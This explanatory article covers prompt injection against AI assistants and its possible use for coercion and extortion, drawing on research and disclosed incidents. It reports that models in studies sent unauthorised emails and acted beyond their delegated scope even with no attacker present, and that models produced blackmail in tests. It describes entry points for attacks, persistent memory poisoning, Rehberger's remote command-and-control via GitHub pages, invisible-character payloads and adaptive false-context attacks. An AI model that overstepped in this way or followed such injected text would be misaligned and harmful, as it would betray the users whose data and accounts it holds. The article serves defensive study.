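# Prompt injection attacks on AI assistants and their use for coercion and extortion

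## What prompt injection, coercion and extortion mean

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. An attacker places text where the model will read it, and the model acts on that text as though it came from someone authorized to give instructions. If the software is an AI assistant with access to a person's mail, files or accounts, the attacker may gain some use of them. The attacker could conceivably use the assistant against that person by having it lie to them or gather material for blackmail.

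### The parts of an AI assistant

A language model is a program that takes text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An AI assistant is a product that uses such a model to answer a user, and it may read web pages or the user's mail and files. Many assistants can also call tools, which are ordinary programs that search a mailbox, open a web page, run code or make a payment. An assistant that can act through tools is an agent. The model's context is all the text available to it when it produces its next output, whatever the source.

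When a user asks a mail assistant to summarise the morning's messages, the context begins with the developer's instructions, which the user normally never sees. They describe the product's purpose, its tools and how to call them. The user's request comes next. The model first outputs a tool call, a short piece of text in a fixed format. Other software reads the call, runs the search and appends the messages it finds to the context, and the model runs again on the longer text. The cycle repeats until the model produces a reply for the user. By then the context holds text from the developer, the user and everyone who wrote to the user that morning. The messages are outside content, and anyone who knows the user's address can send one.

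AI companies have published rules on whose instructions their models should follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public statement of how its models should behave, ranks OpenAI's own rules highest, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Tool outputs and quoted text rank lowest, with "No Authority". The model may use them as information but should ignore any instructions in them unless someone higher up has delegated authority to them. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, is the equivalent document for Anthropic's Claude models. It uses the word "principals" for the parties a model works for: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. The sender of an incoming email has no authority to instruct the model under either scheme.

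Both documents describe how models are meant to behave, and prompt injection exploits the gap between that and how they actually behave. OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully match the *Model Spec*. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

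The rule is less clear when a user delegates authority to a document. In an example from OpenAI, a user tells an assistant to carry out the security updates on a company wiki page, but an attacker has edited the page to include switching off two-factor authentication. Although the user did give the page authority, OpenAI wants the assistant to stop, point out the odd steps and ask the user about them. Whether text carries authority therefore depends partly on what the user meant to delegate, which the model has to infer.

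### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

The programmer Simon Willison (2022) named the attack "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022 in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, though he later credited a Twitter user with using the same phrase four months earlier (Willison, 2025). Preamble had already reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to the company's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). In February 2023, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) named the indirect form, in which the attack comes through content that a model retrieves.

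Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. In SQL injection, the attacker types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a username, and vulnerable software inserts the entry into its own command and runs the result. In prompt injection, a developer similarly joins trusted instructions to text from someone else and sends the combined text to a model. Willison's *Prompt injection* (2025), a series of weblog posts, counts an attack as prompt injection only if it involves this joining. David C accepts the definition but thinks the comparison is dangerous, because databases have a dependable fix and language models may never get one.

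In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the assistant. An example from Riley Goodside prompted Willison's post. Goodside told GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, to translate a text that contained an instruction to ignore the task and output a taunt, and GPT-3 output the taunt. A few days later, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any post about remote work. People began posting instructions to it, and one of them got the bot to announce that "we" would overthrow the president unless he supported remote work. The announcement had the form of a coercive threat, with a condition attached, but it coerced nobody and instead embarrassed the startup.

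In indirect prompt injection, a third party outside the conversation plants the payload, the text containing the attacker's instructions, in content that the assistant will read while serving someone else. David C's example is a job candidate who hides a line in a CV instructing the recruiter's screening software to approve the application. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives two more. In one, a flat-hunter's assistant recommends a poor flat because the listing contained instructions to pick it. In the other, a user asks an agent to deal with the overnight email, and instructions in one of the emails cause it to find the user's bank statements and send them to the attacker. These attacks work the same way, but the email attack does more damage because the agent had access to more information and could send it out.

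Greshake and colleagues mention websites that slip a payload into text a visitor copies, so that the visitor pastes it into a chatbot without reading it. This case is borderline, but it counts as indirect injection because a third party wrote the payload. An injection can also happen without an attacker. Willison reported in 2024 on a demonstration chatbot that answered questions from the documentation for Willison's own software. When asked about the meaning of life, it replied as a witty gerbil. The search step had fetched a sample prompt in the documentation that requested such a gerbil, and the model had followed it.

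A jailbreak is an attempt by the user to get output that the model's maker has trained it to refuse. It targets the model's safety rules, whereas prompt injection targets the application around the model. Willison illustrates the difference with a hypothetical company that buys an "injection detector" trained on jailbreaks. The detector might well catch a request for a napalm recipe framed as a grandmother's bedtime story, but it would probably pass a polite request to find the latest sales figures and forward them to an outside address. The second request contains nothing forbidden, and the user might make it themselves, so it is an attack only because it comes from someone else.

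There is no settled definition of "prompt injection". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, filed jailbreaking under direct prompt injection. Willison, in *51 items tagged "promptinjection"*, called this a misclassification, but grants that the two overlap. Many products impose their content restrictions through the developer's instructions, and a user who overrides those by injection has also jailbroken the product. OpenAI's explanation of November 2025 is narrower. It describes prompt injection as the work of a third party who is neither the user nor the AI, which would exclude Goodside's translation trick. A figure for "prompt injection" given without a definition can therefore count quite different things. The indirect form is the relevant one for harm to the user, since a user who types an attack is not really its victim.

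### Coercion, extortion, blackmail and deception

Coercion means getting someone to act by threatening them with harm. A manager who tells a cashier to sign a false timesheet or lose every weekend shift is coercing the cashier. Extortion means demanding money or another benefit under threat, as when a man threatens to break a shopkeeper's windows unless she pays him each week. Blackmail is extortion in which the threat is to reveal damaging information, as when someone threatens to send photographs of a former partner to their employer unless they pay a thousand pounds. Legal definitions of these terms vary by country, but the everyday senses are enough here.

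Deception means deliberately making someone believe something false. For example, a caller might pose as the bank's fraud department and ask for a security code. Unlike a coerced person, who knows they are giving in, a deceived person may think they are being sensible.

The two often combine. A swindler who writes to strangers claiming to have webcam footage of them is making a blackmail demand based on a lie. Bluffing is easier than real blackmail because the attacker needs only a message that the victim believes, not actual compromising material. Similarly, a hijacked assistant (one that is following an attacker's injected instructions) could bluff its user just by writing a threat. To really blackmail the user, it would need to find something compromising, and somebody would have to be able to carry out the threat.

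Prompt injection can also involve deception at two points. OpenAI classes the attack as social engineering, which means tricking people into breaking security, and compares it with phishing emails. On that view, the payload first misleads the model. The assistant, which has the credibility of a product the user chose and relies on, may then mislead the user.

A hijacked assistant can also steer its user without stating anything false. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) imagined a seller who controlled only the text attached to their own product and knew nothing about the user. The injected text told the assistant in general terms to keep the product in view, tie it to whatever the user cared about and offer help with next steps. The assistant supplied the specifics from the user's preferences and history, which it could access. With GPT-5 as the assistant and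 six models playing the users, approval of the seller's product rose by an average of 77.4 percentage points in one test environment, and by 47.0 and 33.7 points in two others. Real buyers might be harder to persuade than simulated ones.

The attack did not change the public facts about any product, and every detail of the assistant's pitch could be accurate. It still seems right to call this a narrow kind of deception, because the user holds a false belief about whom the advice serves. As Wang and colleagues point out, permission to publish content about a product gives the publisher no authority over the agent that reads it. Their experiment involved no threats, so it is evidence about influence, not coercion.

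### Four things that press reports run together

A headline about AI and blackmail could refer to any of the following.

- An attacker hijacks someone's assistant with injected text and turns it on its user. Willison has sketched a mild version, in which hidden instructions make the assistant encode some private data and then show a false error message, asking the user to paste the code into the attacker's website to recover lost work.
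- A criminal uses AI as a tool for extortion. The criminal is the user here, and asks a model to draft threats, say, or to sort through stolen files. Nobody's assistant has changed sides. If the model refuses, the criminal's remedy is a jailbreak.
- A model resorts to blackmail in a test, with no attacker present. Researchers supply a goal and some compromising information, and the model produces the threat as a means to that goal.
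- Injected text puts pressure on the model itself. The payload might assert that many people will die unless the model complies. OpenAI lists moral appeals of this sort among the arguments that should not sway its models from higher-ranking instructions. The threat is aimed at a program, and no person need ever see it.

These can usually be told apart by who wrote the instruction and who is being threatened. A single incident can still fit two descriptions, for instance if a payload threatens the model to make it threaten the user.

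The hijacked assistant is the subject here, and the other three serve as incomplete evidence about it. Criminals' own use of AI shows what extortionists want from a model, but they control the tool they are using, and getting the same work out of a stranger's assistant is harder. Tests without an attacker help show whether a model will write a blackmail message at all when it has the material. A model that does so in pursuit of its assigned goal might still refuse when the order arrives in an email from an unknown sender, or it might comply more readily because the order already supplies the threat. Pressure on the model is one of many styles of payload. Its success rate measures how easily an attacker can take control, but doesn't show whether the user would give in.

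## Why a model obeys instructions hidden in its data

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's mail, which includes a stranger's message containing an instruction to forward a contract to an outside address. The instruction has no effect until the assistant's search brings the message into the context, but the attacker doesn't need to do anything after sending it.

### From an email to a wrong action

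The software labels each part of the context with its role, such as the developer's instructions, the user's request or tool output. It then splits the whole text into tokens and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers the model can compute with. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) points out that this conversion doesn't depend on who wrote the text. The word "send" in a stranger's email produces the same vector as "send" in the user's request.

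The vectors then pass through the model's layers. In each layer, attention updates the vector at every position with a weighted sum of information from that position and earlier ones. When the model chooses its next token, this sum mixes information from the developer's, the user's and the stranger's text. Nothing in the standard design forces the stranger's contribution to zero, and a model that completely ignored the stranger's text could not summarise it.

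The model's output is a probability for each possible next token. If the most likely continuation is a tool call that forwards the contract, the model will probably produce that call. The surrounding software runs it with the user's access to the mailbox, so the mail server receives what looks like an ordinary request from the user. In a basic assistant, no component outside the model checks whether the user asked for the email.

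Role labels should prevent this, since companies train models to use them to decide whose instructions to follow. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much the labels matter inside the model. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in five different role labels and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the label from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same under every label, the probe could learn only the effect of the label. They then wrapped user messages from 200 real conversations in tool-output labels. In four open-weight models, the probe gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the messages were user text, and at most 20% that they were tool output. These models seem to identify the speaker mostly from how the text sounds.

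Attacks succeeded more often when this confusion was stronger. Ye and colleagues hid a fixed command to leak a file in web pages that an agent had to summarise, and varied only the wording around the command. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent leaked the file 2% of the time when the probe rated the command least user-like and 70% of the time when the rating was most user-like. Simply stating that the command came from the user could raise the rating.

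In another experiment, researchers tried to get harmful requests past several models with text that imitated the models' own reasoning. Absurd justifications worked about as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%), but rewriting the same arguments in a different style cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. This makes it doubtful that the models were weighing the arguments at all. The probe results cover models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones might track the labels better.

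Pant and colleagues derive a limit on how well any procedure could identify a text's source from the model's internal vectors. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, measures the difference between the two distributions of vectors, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, the best procedure would be wrong 5% of the time. The initial word vectors are certain to overlap because everyone uses the same words. For vectors deeper in the model, which also reflect the surrounding text, the proof assumes some overlap. The proof rules out a perfect guarantee, but a very low error rate remains possible.

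### Why the database fix does not carry over

The dependable fix for SQL injection is the parameterised query. The developer sends the database a command with a placeholder in it, and the database treats whatever fills the placeholder as a value. If an attacker types a deletion command into the username field, the database just searches for a user with that text as their name. The protection does not depend on recognising the attack, so it also works against new ones.

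David C argues that such a fix can't be applied to a language model. A database handles commands and values differently, whereas a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can train a model to favour instructions over data, or mark for it which parts are data, but they are adding a distinction that the mechanism itself lacks. David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit the damage it could do.

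A different architecture might restore the boundary between trusted and untrusted text. The proof by Pant and colleagues does not apply to a model that processes the two in separate encoders, or to one that blocks attention from untrusted text to the parts that control actions.

Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would not stop every attack, because an attacker can do harm without giving any instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that hostile data can still corrupt the details an agent passes to its tools. Suppose a user tells an assistant to pay the plumber's invoice, and a fraudster has sent a copy of the invoice with a different account number. The assistant obeys only the user, but the fraudster still gets the money. A parameterised query would also store the false account number, but people don't rely on a database to decide whether to pay.

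An assistant also has to let outside text change what it does. If a colleague writes that a meeting has moved to four o'clock, the user may well want the assistant to update the calendar. Pant and colleagues' security requirement therefore allows an outside message to affect the model's decisions through its meaning, but not through irrelevant features such as how the sender encoded it, so the requirement does not rule out a well-written lie.

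### Override commands and false context

There are two broad kinds of payload. An override command openly tells the model to drop its current instructions and do something else. False context may contain no order at all, only false claims that would justify the action the attacker wants if they were true, such as that the user has already approved it or that company policy requires it.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a shift from override commands towards false context. Early attackers could put a direct instruction in a Wikipedia article, and models would often follow it. Newer models resist this better, and OpenAI finds that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. Its example, which outside researchers reported in 2025, is an email that reads like a routine follow-up to a restructuring meeting. The email says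 the recipient's assistant is fully authorised to look up an employee's details and submit them to a compliance system. It worked half the time in tests where the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails. OpenAI argues that detecting such a message is as hard for a filter as detecting a lie, often without the context needed to check it.

In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) offer a finer taxonomy, PIAtlas, which sorts payloads by how the attacker builds the text, regardless of what the attacker wants or how the text arrives. Its six classes divide into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. Each class covers one thing an attacker can change about the text while asking for the same action.

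Damianakis and Psounis used a language model to classify 4,663 attack templates from thirteen public benchmarks and 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition whose entrants revised their emails against a simulated assistant with active defences. The table shows the share of templates in each class. The shares total more than 100% because a template can belong to several classes.

| Class | What the attacker changes | Benchmarks | LLMail-Inject |
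|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself, for instance by cancelling earlier ones | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source, for instance by imitating a system message | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | How easily a filter can read the text | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | The role or world in which the model judges the request | 14% | 4% |
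| Output coercion | The form of the reply, for instance by forbidding a refusal | 8% | 12% |

False context falls mostly under social engineering. Output coercion, despite its name, does not involve coercing a person. Disguise and persuasion were far more common in the competition, where entrants could adapt to a defence, than in the benchmarks. Most of the entrants' submissions failed, so the table shows what attackers tried rather than what worked. Damianakis and Psounis also examined thirteen publicly disclosed incidents from 2024 to 2026. By contrast, all thirteen involved instruction manipulation and only two involved social engineering. Many depended mainly on how the text reached the model or appeared on screen.

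Some social engineering payloads use tactics that would count as coercion or bribery if the target were a person. In a false dilemma, the attacker presents two options that both favour compliance. In an appeal to duty, the attacker claims that a model that refuses is failing in its purpose of helping. Attackers also promise money or points in a game, or threaten harm to the user, to third parties or to the model itself. Damianakis and Psounis think these tactics work because models learn from human writing, which reflects human susceptibility to pressure, and because later training makes them cooperative.

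Open pressure may nevertheless be a poor choice for an attacker. In 180 evaluations from *AgentPhishing* (2026), a benchmark of email agents under attack, agents missed the attack 51 times and complied 21 times. They missed it less often when the email invoked authority or urgency, though the correlations were weak (−0.15 and −0.20, where −1 would be a perfect negative relationship). *AgentPhishing* suggests this is because agents recognise overt pressure more easily than a request that looks like the next step in existing work.

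*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found that the most successful appeals against web agents varied by model. Appeals to consistency or to what others were doing succeeded most often against GPT-5, and appeals to authority succeeded most often against DeepSeek-R1. Across all the models, appeals to authority accounted for 13.7% of successful attacks and appeals to what others do for 18.1%. These shares depend partly on how often the researchers tried each appeal.

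### Prompt injection as a breach of context

The definition of prompt injection as instructions hidden in data fits false context badly. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, propose another, based on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Her theory, called contextual integrity, judges a flow of information by whether it fits the norms of its setting. A doctor may properly send a patient's test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer, although the results are the same. Five parameters describe a flow, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply them to an assistant's actions:

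- The sender is whoever originated the request.
- The receiver is whoever gets the result, such as the recipient of an email.
- The subject is the person whose data or interests are at stake. This may be someone other than the user.
- The information type covers the kind of data involved and, for an assistant, the kind of action.
- The transmission principle is the condition that makes the flow acceptable. For an assistant, this is mainly what the user has delegated.

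On this account, many payloads work by supplying a false value for one of the five parameters. A forged system message misstates the sender, and an invented approval misstates the transmission principle. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. Whether paying is proper depends on whether the approval exists, but the email's wording is the same either way.

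An assistant that gets all five parameters right still has to judge whether the action is legitimate. An attacker can try to sway that judgement too, for instance by claiming that an important client will leave unless someone replies.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested existing defences on 4,200 pairs of model-written emails. The emails in each pair had the same businesslike body and differed in one clause. One version claimed that the recipient's assistant already had permission to act, while the other might say only that an automated reply would be fine. They combined each email with two kinds of user request, one that asked the assistant only to read and summarise and one that authorised it to reply.

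They first ran two of Meta's injection detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on all 8,400 emails. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random email with the false claim a higher suspicion score than a random email without it. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59. The test was hard because the detectors look for typical injection wording, which neither version of the emails contained. They were also given only the email, and nobody can tell from an email alone whether the user has given permission. The detectors evidently do not cover false context, but the test did not measure how well they catch override commands.

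Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then gave the emails to two models that could send mail: Llama-3.3-70B and SecAlign-70B, a version of it with extra training against prompt injection. When the user had asked only for a summary, any reply was unauthorised. Given the false claim, Llama still replied in 54.0% of cases and SecAlign in 88.2%. They suggest that the extra training suppressed responses to recognisable attack patterns, or was designed for a simpler setting in which the assistant should never act on outside text. When the user had authorised replies, both models sent them over 97% of the time.

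The false claim made little difference here. Without it, the two models still sent unauthorised replies 49.8% and 85.1% of the time, so most failures were ordinary overstepping. The developer's instructions probably encouraged this by telling the assistant to send mail directly when appropriate and not to ask the user first. The comparison covers only one safety-trained model.

Neither model sent anything when given 4,300 emails containing injections from LLMail-Inject, but the safety-trained model flagged only 54.6% of them as suspicious, compared with 89.8% for the ordinary model.

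False claims became far more effective when an attacker could revise them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write emails intended to make another instance of the same model send an unauthorised reply. The attacking model had the target's developer instructions. After each failure, a judge model assessed how the target had treated the claimed permission, and the attacker tried again. There were three runs of up to fifteen emails each. This adaptive attack succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with a 0.67% success rate for the original emails.

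Revision explains only part of the gap, because the attacker's first email already worked in 61.4% of cases. The attacker's instructions had steered it towards making the permission appear to come from the user's earlier words. In one scenario, the target flagged the unrevised email as a prompt injection, but after revision it treated the same permission as something the user had explicitly stated.

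The best emails also worked on other models without further changes, succeeding against GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 89.3% and Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian counted an attack as successful if the assistant used its tool for sending mail, even for a routine acknowledgement, so these figures do not show how often an attacker could obtain private files. Newer models may do better, but Damianakis and Psounis mention preliminary tests on models including GPT-6 Sol in which an adaptive attacker succeeded at least once on a high but unstated share of tasks.

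In a second version of the attack, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian told the attacker not to invent quotations or approvals and to rely on arguments, such as how not replying would harm the user. This rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It succeeded in 79.0% of cases against GPT-5.2, but the attacker sometimes broke its rules by claiming that the user had agreed, so Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat that result as qualitative.

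Models also overstepped when nobody was attacking. In 300 scenarios, the user gave the assistant a limited job, and someone then asked it for something outside that job. Three models complied between 29.9% and 36.2% of the time. When the conversation contained examples of proper requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell to 7.0% and the other two models' rates fell to about 24%.

In another 100 scenarios, a colleague's email asked for both an authorised internal task and an unauthorised message to an outsider. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of them, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12% and the others' to zero. An attacker could exploit this weakness by attaching a bad request to a legitimate one, without forging anything.

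### Whether a complete defence is impossible

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue that no policy can stop every such attack without blocking some legitimate requests. Suppose the refund email arrives and the assistant cannot check the approval. The department head may really have approved the refund, or an attacker may have invented the approval and written exactly the same email. The assistant has the same information in both cases, so it must pay with the same probability, *p*, in both. It carries out the attack with probability *p* and refuses a legitimate refund with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or higher. A more intelligent model would do no better, because its context would still lack the fact that separates the two cases.

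The same reasoning covers appeals to the user's interests. When a message warns that a client is about to leave, a quick reply helps the user if the warning is true, but an attacker can write the same warning about an invented client.

The algebra is correct, but it applies only when the two situations look identical to the assistant. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that further verification can remove the ambiguity. If the assistant can look up the approval in the finance system, or reach the department head through a channel the attacker does not control, the situations no longer look identical and the theorem does not apply. Asking the user can also work, though it makes the assistant less autonomous.

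The word "always" in their title is therefore justified only if some false story will remain indistinguishable from a true one whatever checks the assistant has. They do not prove this, but argue that attackers can invent contexts without limit while each check covers only some of them. Their conclusion is plausible for a general-purpose assistant, which must often act on claims about urgency or someone's wishes that no record can confirm or refute, but much less plausible for a narrow assistant whose few actions all depend on facts it can look up.

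Verification can also go wrong after the check. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) examines systems in which one agent passes a claim of authorisation to another. If the handover omits the note that nobody has verified the claim, a monitoring system further along lacks the information it needs to interpret the claim correctly.

Barring an action altogether sets *p* to zero. The attack then never succeeds, and the only errors left are refusals of legitimate requests. This is consistent with the theorem, which fixes the sum of the two error rates but not how often such cases arise or how much harm each error does. The tradeoff can be worthwhile, since most users would lose little if an incoming email could never make their assistant send tax records to a new address.

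Software outside the model has to enforce the restriction, because an attacker can try to talk the model out of a rule that is only another sentence in its context. The impossibility proof by Pant and colleagues likewise does not cover systems in which an external policy engine decides which tool calls go through. OpenAI compares the arrangement to a customer service desk, where customers may lie to the staff or threaten them, but a separate system limits the refunds the staff can give. David C recommends giving a model only the privileges of the person whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A model processing a stranger's email would then have almost no privileges.

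Such limits cover only specified actions. An attacker can still try to corrupt the details of a permitted action, as in the invoice example. A developer also cannot bar an assistant from answering its user. If a stranger's email causes the assistant to give a false answer, there may be no tool call for the software to block.

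## How injected instructions reach an assistant and persist

To misuse someone's assistant, an attacker first has to get malicious instructions into its context. Anything the assistant reads can be an entry point. The main entry points differ in who can write to them, what the user has to do before the assistant reads the text, and whether the user would notice that text.

| Entry point | Who can write there | What the user must do | Whether the user can see the text |
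|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | The site's owner and anyone who can post a comment or review | Ask something that leads the assistant to the page | Often not, since a page can hide text |
| Email | Anyone who knows the address | Ask about their mail | Only if they open the message, and not if the sender has hidden the text |
| Calendar invitations | Anyone who can send one | Ask about their schedule | Only if they open the event's details |
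| Shared documents | The author and anyone with editing rights | Upload or link the document, or let the assistant search a drive that contains it | Not if the text matches the background |
| Code repositories | Contributors and, on many public projects, anyone who files a bug report | Set a coding agent to work on the project | Usually, unless the attacker uses invisible characters |
| Tool and service outputs | The tool's operator and anyone whose text the tool passes on | Connect the tool once | Rarely, because the output goes straight to the model |
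| Add-on skills | The skill's author | Install the skill | Yes, if they read its files |

An attacker without a website can plant instructions in a comment under someone else's article. As a safeguard, ChatGPT uses a second model, SearchGPT, to open web pages. SearchGPT has no access to the user's memories, which are notes that ChatGPT keeps about a person between conversations. *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, an advisory from the security company Tenable, describes how researchers got around this safeguard. They got SearchGPT to include instructions in its answer, which ChatGPT then read and followed. An attacker could use this method to alter or steal the memories of someone who had only asked for a summary of a popular article. OpenAI had not deployed a fix when the advisory was published.

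A link can also contain the injected instructions. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI products, includes one called HashJack, which puts the instructions after the # sign in a web address, so the page itself can be harmless.

Email, invitations and shared documents let an attacker choose the victim, which is harder with a web page. In two of the surveyed attacks, EchoLeak against Microsoft 365 Copilot and GeminiJack against Google's Gemini Enterprise, the victim did not have to click on anything. For GeminiJack, the attacker only had to share a document or send an invitation. In a separate study, researchers attacked Google Assistant through calendar invitations alone. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025) lists images and video transcripts as further carriers, and mentions academics who hid prompts in their papers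 to win favourable reviews from AI reviewers.

To fix a bug in a public project, a coding agent has to read the bug report, which is text from a stranger. In *Agentic Problems and the Rise of Zombie AIs*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger (2026) describes payloads written in Unicode characters that are invisible on screen but that some models can read. Another payload, in a code comment, made GitHub Copilot turn on a setting that automatically approves all its later commands. Microsoft patched that flaw in August 2025. Willison (2025) reports in *The Summer of Johann* that by the middle of that month Rehberger had published prompt injection flaws in ten products, mostly coding agents.

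Tool outputs can contain text from people the tool's operator doesn't know. In an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, researchers submitted a payload through a web form for sales enquiries, and the assistant later read it in the customer records. Injected instructions can also arrive through a tool's description. Wang and colleagues cite ToolHijacker, an attack that adds a document to an agent's tool library so that the agent picks the attacker's tool for a particular job.

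A skill is a set of written instructions that teaches an agent a task, so a user who installs a stranger's skill is choosing to let the agent follow that stranger's instructions. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) notes that people also copy each other's agent settings from public repositories. It cites a report by the security company Snyk on malicious skills from the ClawHub skill marketplace that altered agents' memory files.

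### Assistants that act unprompted

Most of these routes depend on the user asking for something, but a proactive assistant follows the user's activity and decides when to offer help. The simulated seller in Wang and colleagues' experiments attacked assistants of this kind. The researchers call the method provider-side injection because providers normally control the text that describes their products or services.

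Wang and colleagues also tested the parts of the seller's text separately in one environment, with GPT-5 as both the assistant and the simulated user. Approval was 11.8% with neutral text and 43.8% when the injected text only kept attention on the product. Tying the product to the user's own concerns raised approval to 79.9%, and adding an offer of further help raised it to 88.2%. Without the personal connection, the offer of help did not raise approval, which was 34.0%.

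A smaller experiment, closer to pressure, used 25 tasks in which the provider wanted something that would take the user time or effort, such as taking on an unpaid responsibility. Each conversation could run for up to five exchanges. The simulated user fully agreed in two tasks without the injected text and in six with it. When the user resisted, the assistant's next reply supported the provider's goal 31.3% of the time with the injection and 20.8% without it. The samples are small, but the injected text stayed the same throughout, and the assistant generated its own answer to each objection.

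### How instructions outlast a conversation

An injected payload normally disappears with the rest of the context when a conversation ends. To persist, it must be stored somewhere the assistant will read again. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) lists agent memories, workspace files, databases and the saved state of connected applications as possible locations. The stored text has no effect until it re-enters the context.

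Brodt and colleagues distinguish two ways injected instructions can persist. They call a poisoned email's persistence retrieval-dependent, because the email returns only when a later search fetches it. A poisoned entry in ChatGPT's memory is retrieval-independent, because the product adds it to every conversation, whatever the user asks about.

Rehberger's attacks on ChatGPT in 2024 show the stronger form of persistence. OpenAI introduced the memory feature that February and extended it to free and several paid plans in September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). ChatGPT saved a memory by calling a tool. Rehberger got ChatGPT to reveal the developer's instructions and found that saved memories appeared at the end of them in each new conversation. Once saved as a memory, a sentence from a stranger's document could therefore move from a part of the context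 with no authority to one with a great deal of it.

Rehberger described the first demonstrations in *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*, on the blog Embrace The Red. In one, the user asked about a Google Doc, and every bullet point in it became a memory that ChatGPT used in a later conversation. An uploaded image could also create memories. A web page failed at first because ChatGPT read it but did not call the memory tool, and Rehberger's workaround succeeded only some of the time. The visible sign of an attack was a "Memory updated" notice above the reply. One payload could create dozens of false memories, and another could delete all the real ones. Rehberger reported the problem in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security vulnerability.

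Rehberger's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, published on Embrace The Red, describes a demonstration with worse consequences. The user asked ChatGPT's Mac app to look at a web page containing injected instructions. ChatGPT then saved an instruction in its long-term memory to add the user's messages and its own replies to the address of an invisible image on Rehberger's server. In every later conversation, the app sent this text to the server when it requested the image, even if the user never visited the page again.

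Rehberger sent OpenAI this demonstration in June 2024. In September, OpenAI fixed the app so that it checked addresses before loading images from them, as the web version had done since December 2023. This blocked the route for sending data out, but instructions in web pages and documents could still create memories, a weakness that Tenable's attack later exploited. Embrace The Red advised users to review their saved memories regularly. OODA Loop's *New hack uses prompt injection to corrupt Gemini’s long-term memory* reports that Rehberger also got past Google's defences.

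### Steering an assistant remotely

The spyware memory always did the same thing, but in Embrace The Red's *AI Domination*, Rehberger showed how an attacker could keep changing the instructions. The planted memory told ChatGPT to open a page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, at the start of each conversation and follow the instructions there. Each visit led to the next page in a numbered series, so Rehberger could give a new instruction by posting another page. ChatGPT would open these pages because OpenAI's address check treated GitHub as safe.

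The first instruction changed the user's name in ChatGPT's memory. Another made ChatGPT generate a picture of the user, whom the false memories described as a 102-year-old called Neo. Rehberger also found a way to send data back to the attacker through a Microsoft storage service that passed the address check and let its customers read their own logs. An attacker with both channels could read what the user had written and base the next instruction on it.

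Security specialists call this arrangement command and control. This version was slow because ChatGPT fetched instructions only when the user started a conversation or greeted it. Rehberger disclosed the technique to OpenAI in early October 2024 and recommended asking users for confirmation before storing any memory.

### How reliably planted text takes hold

These demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but not how often it works. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) separately measured whether the assistant stores a false memory about the user, whether a later conversation retrieves it, and whether the assistant then acts on it. They had a model refine a reusable payload over repeated attempts, then hid it in documents such as news articles and legal filings. The test set contained 700 combinations of a document and a false memory.

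GPT-5.5 stored the false memory up to 99.8% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 false memories meant to change an agent's actions. In tests of conversational behaviour where separate software managed the memories, the full attack chain achieved the attacker's goal 41.0% to 73.9% of the time.

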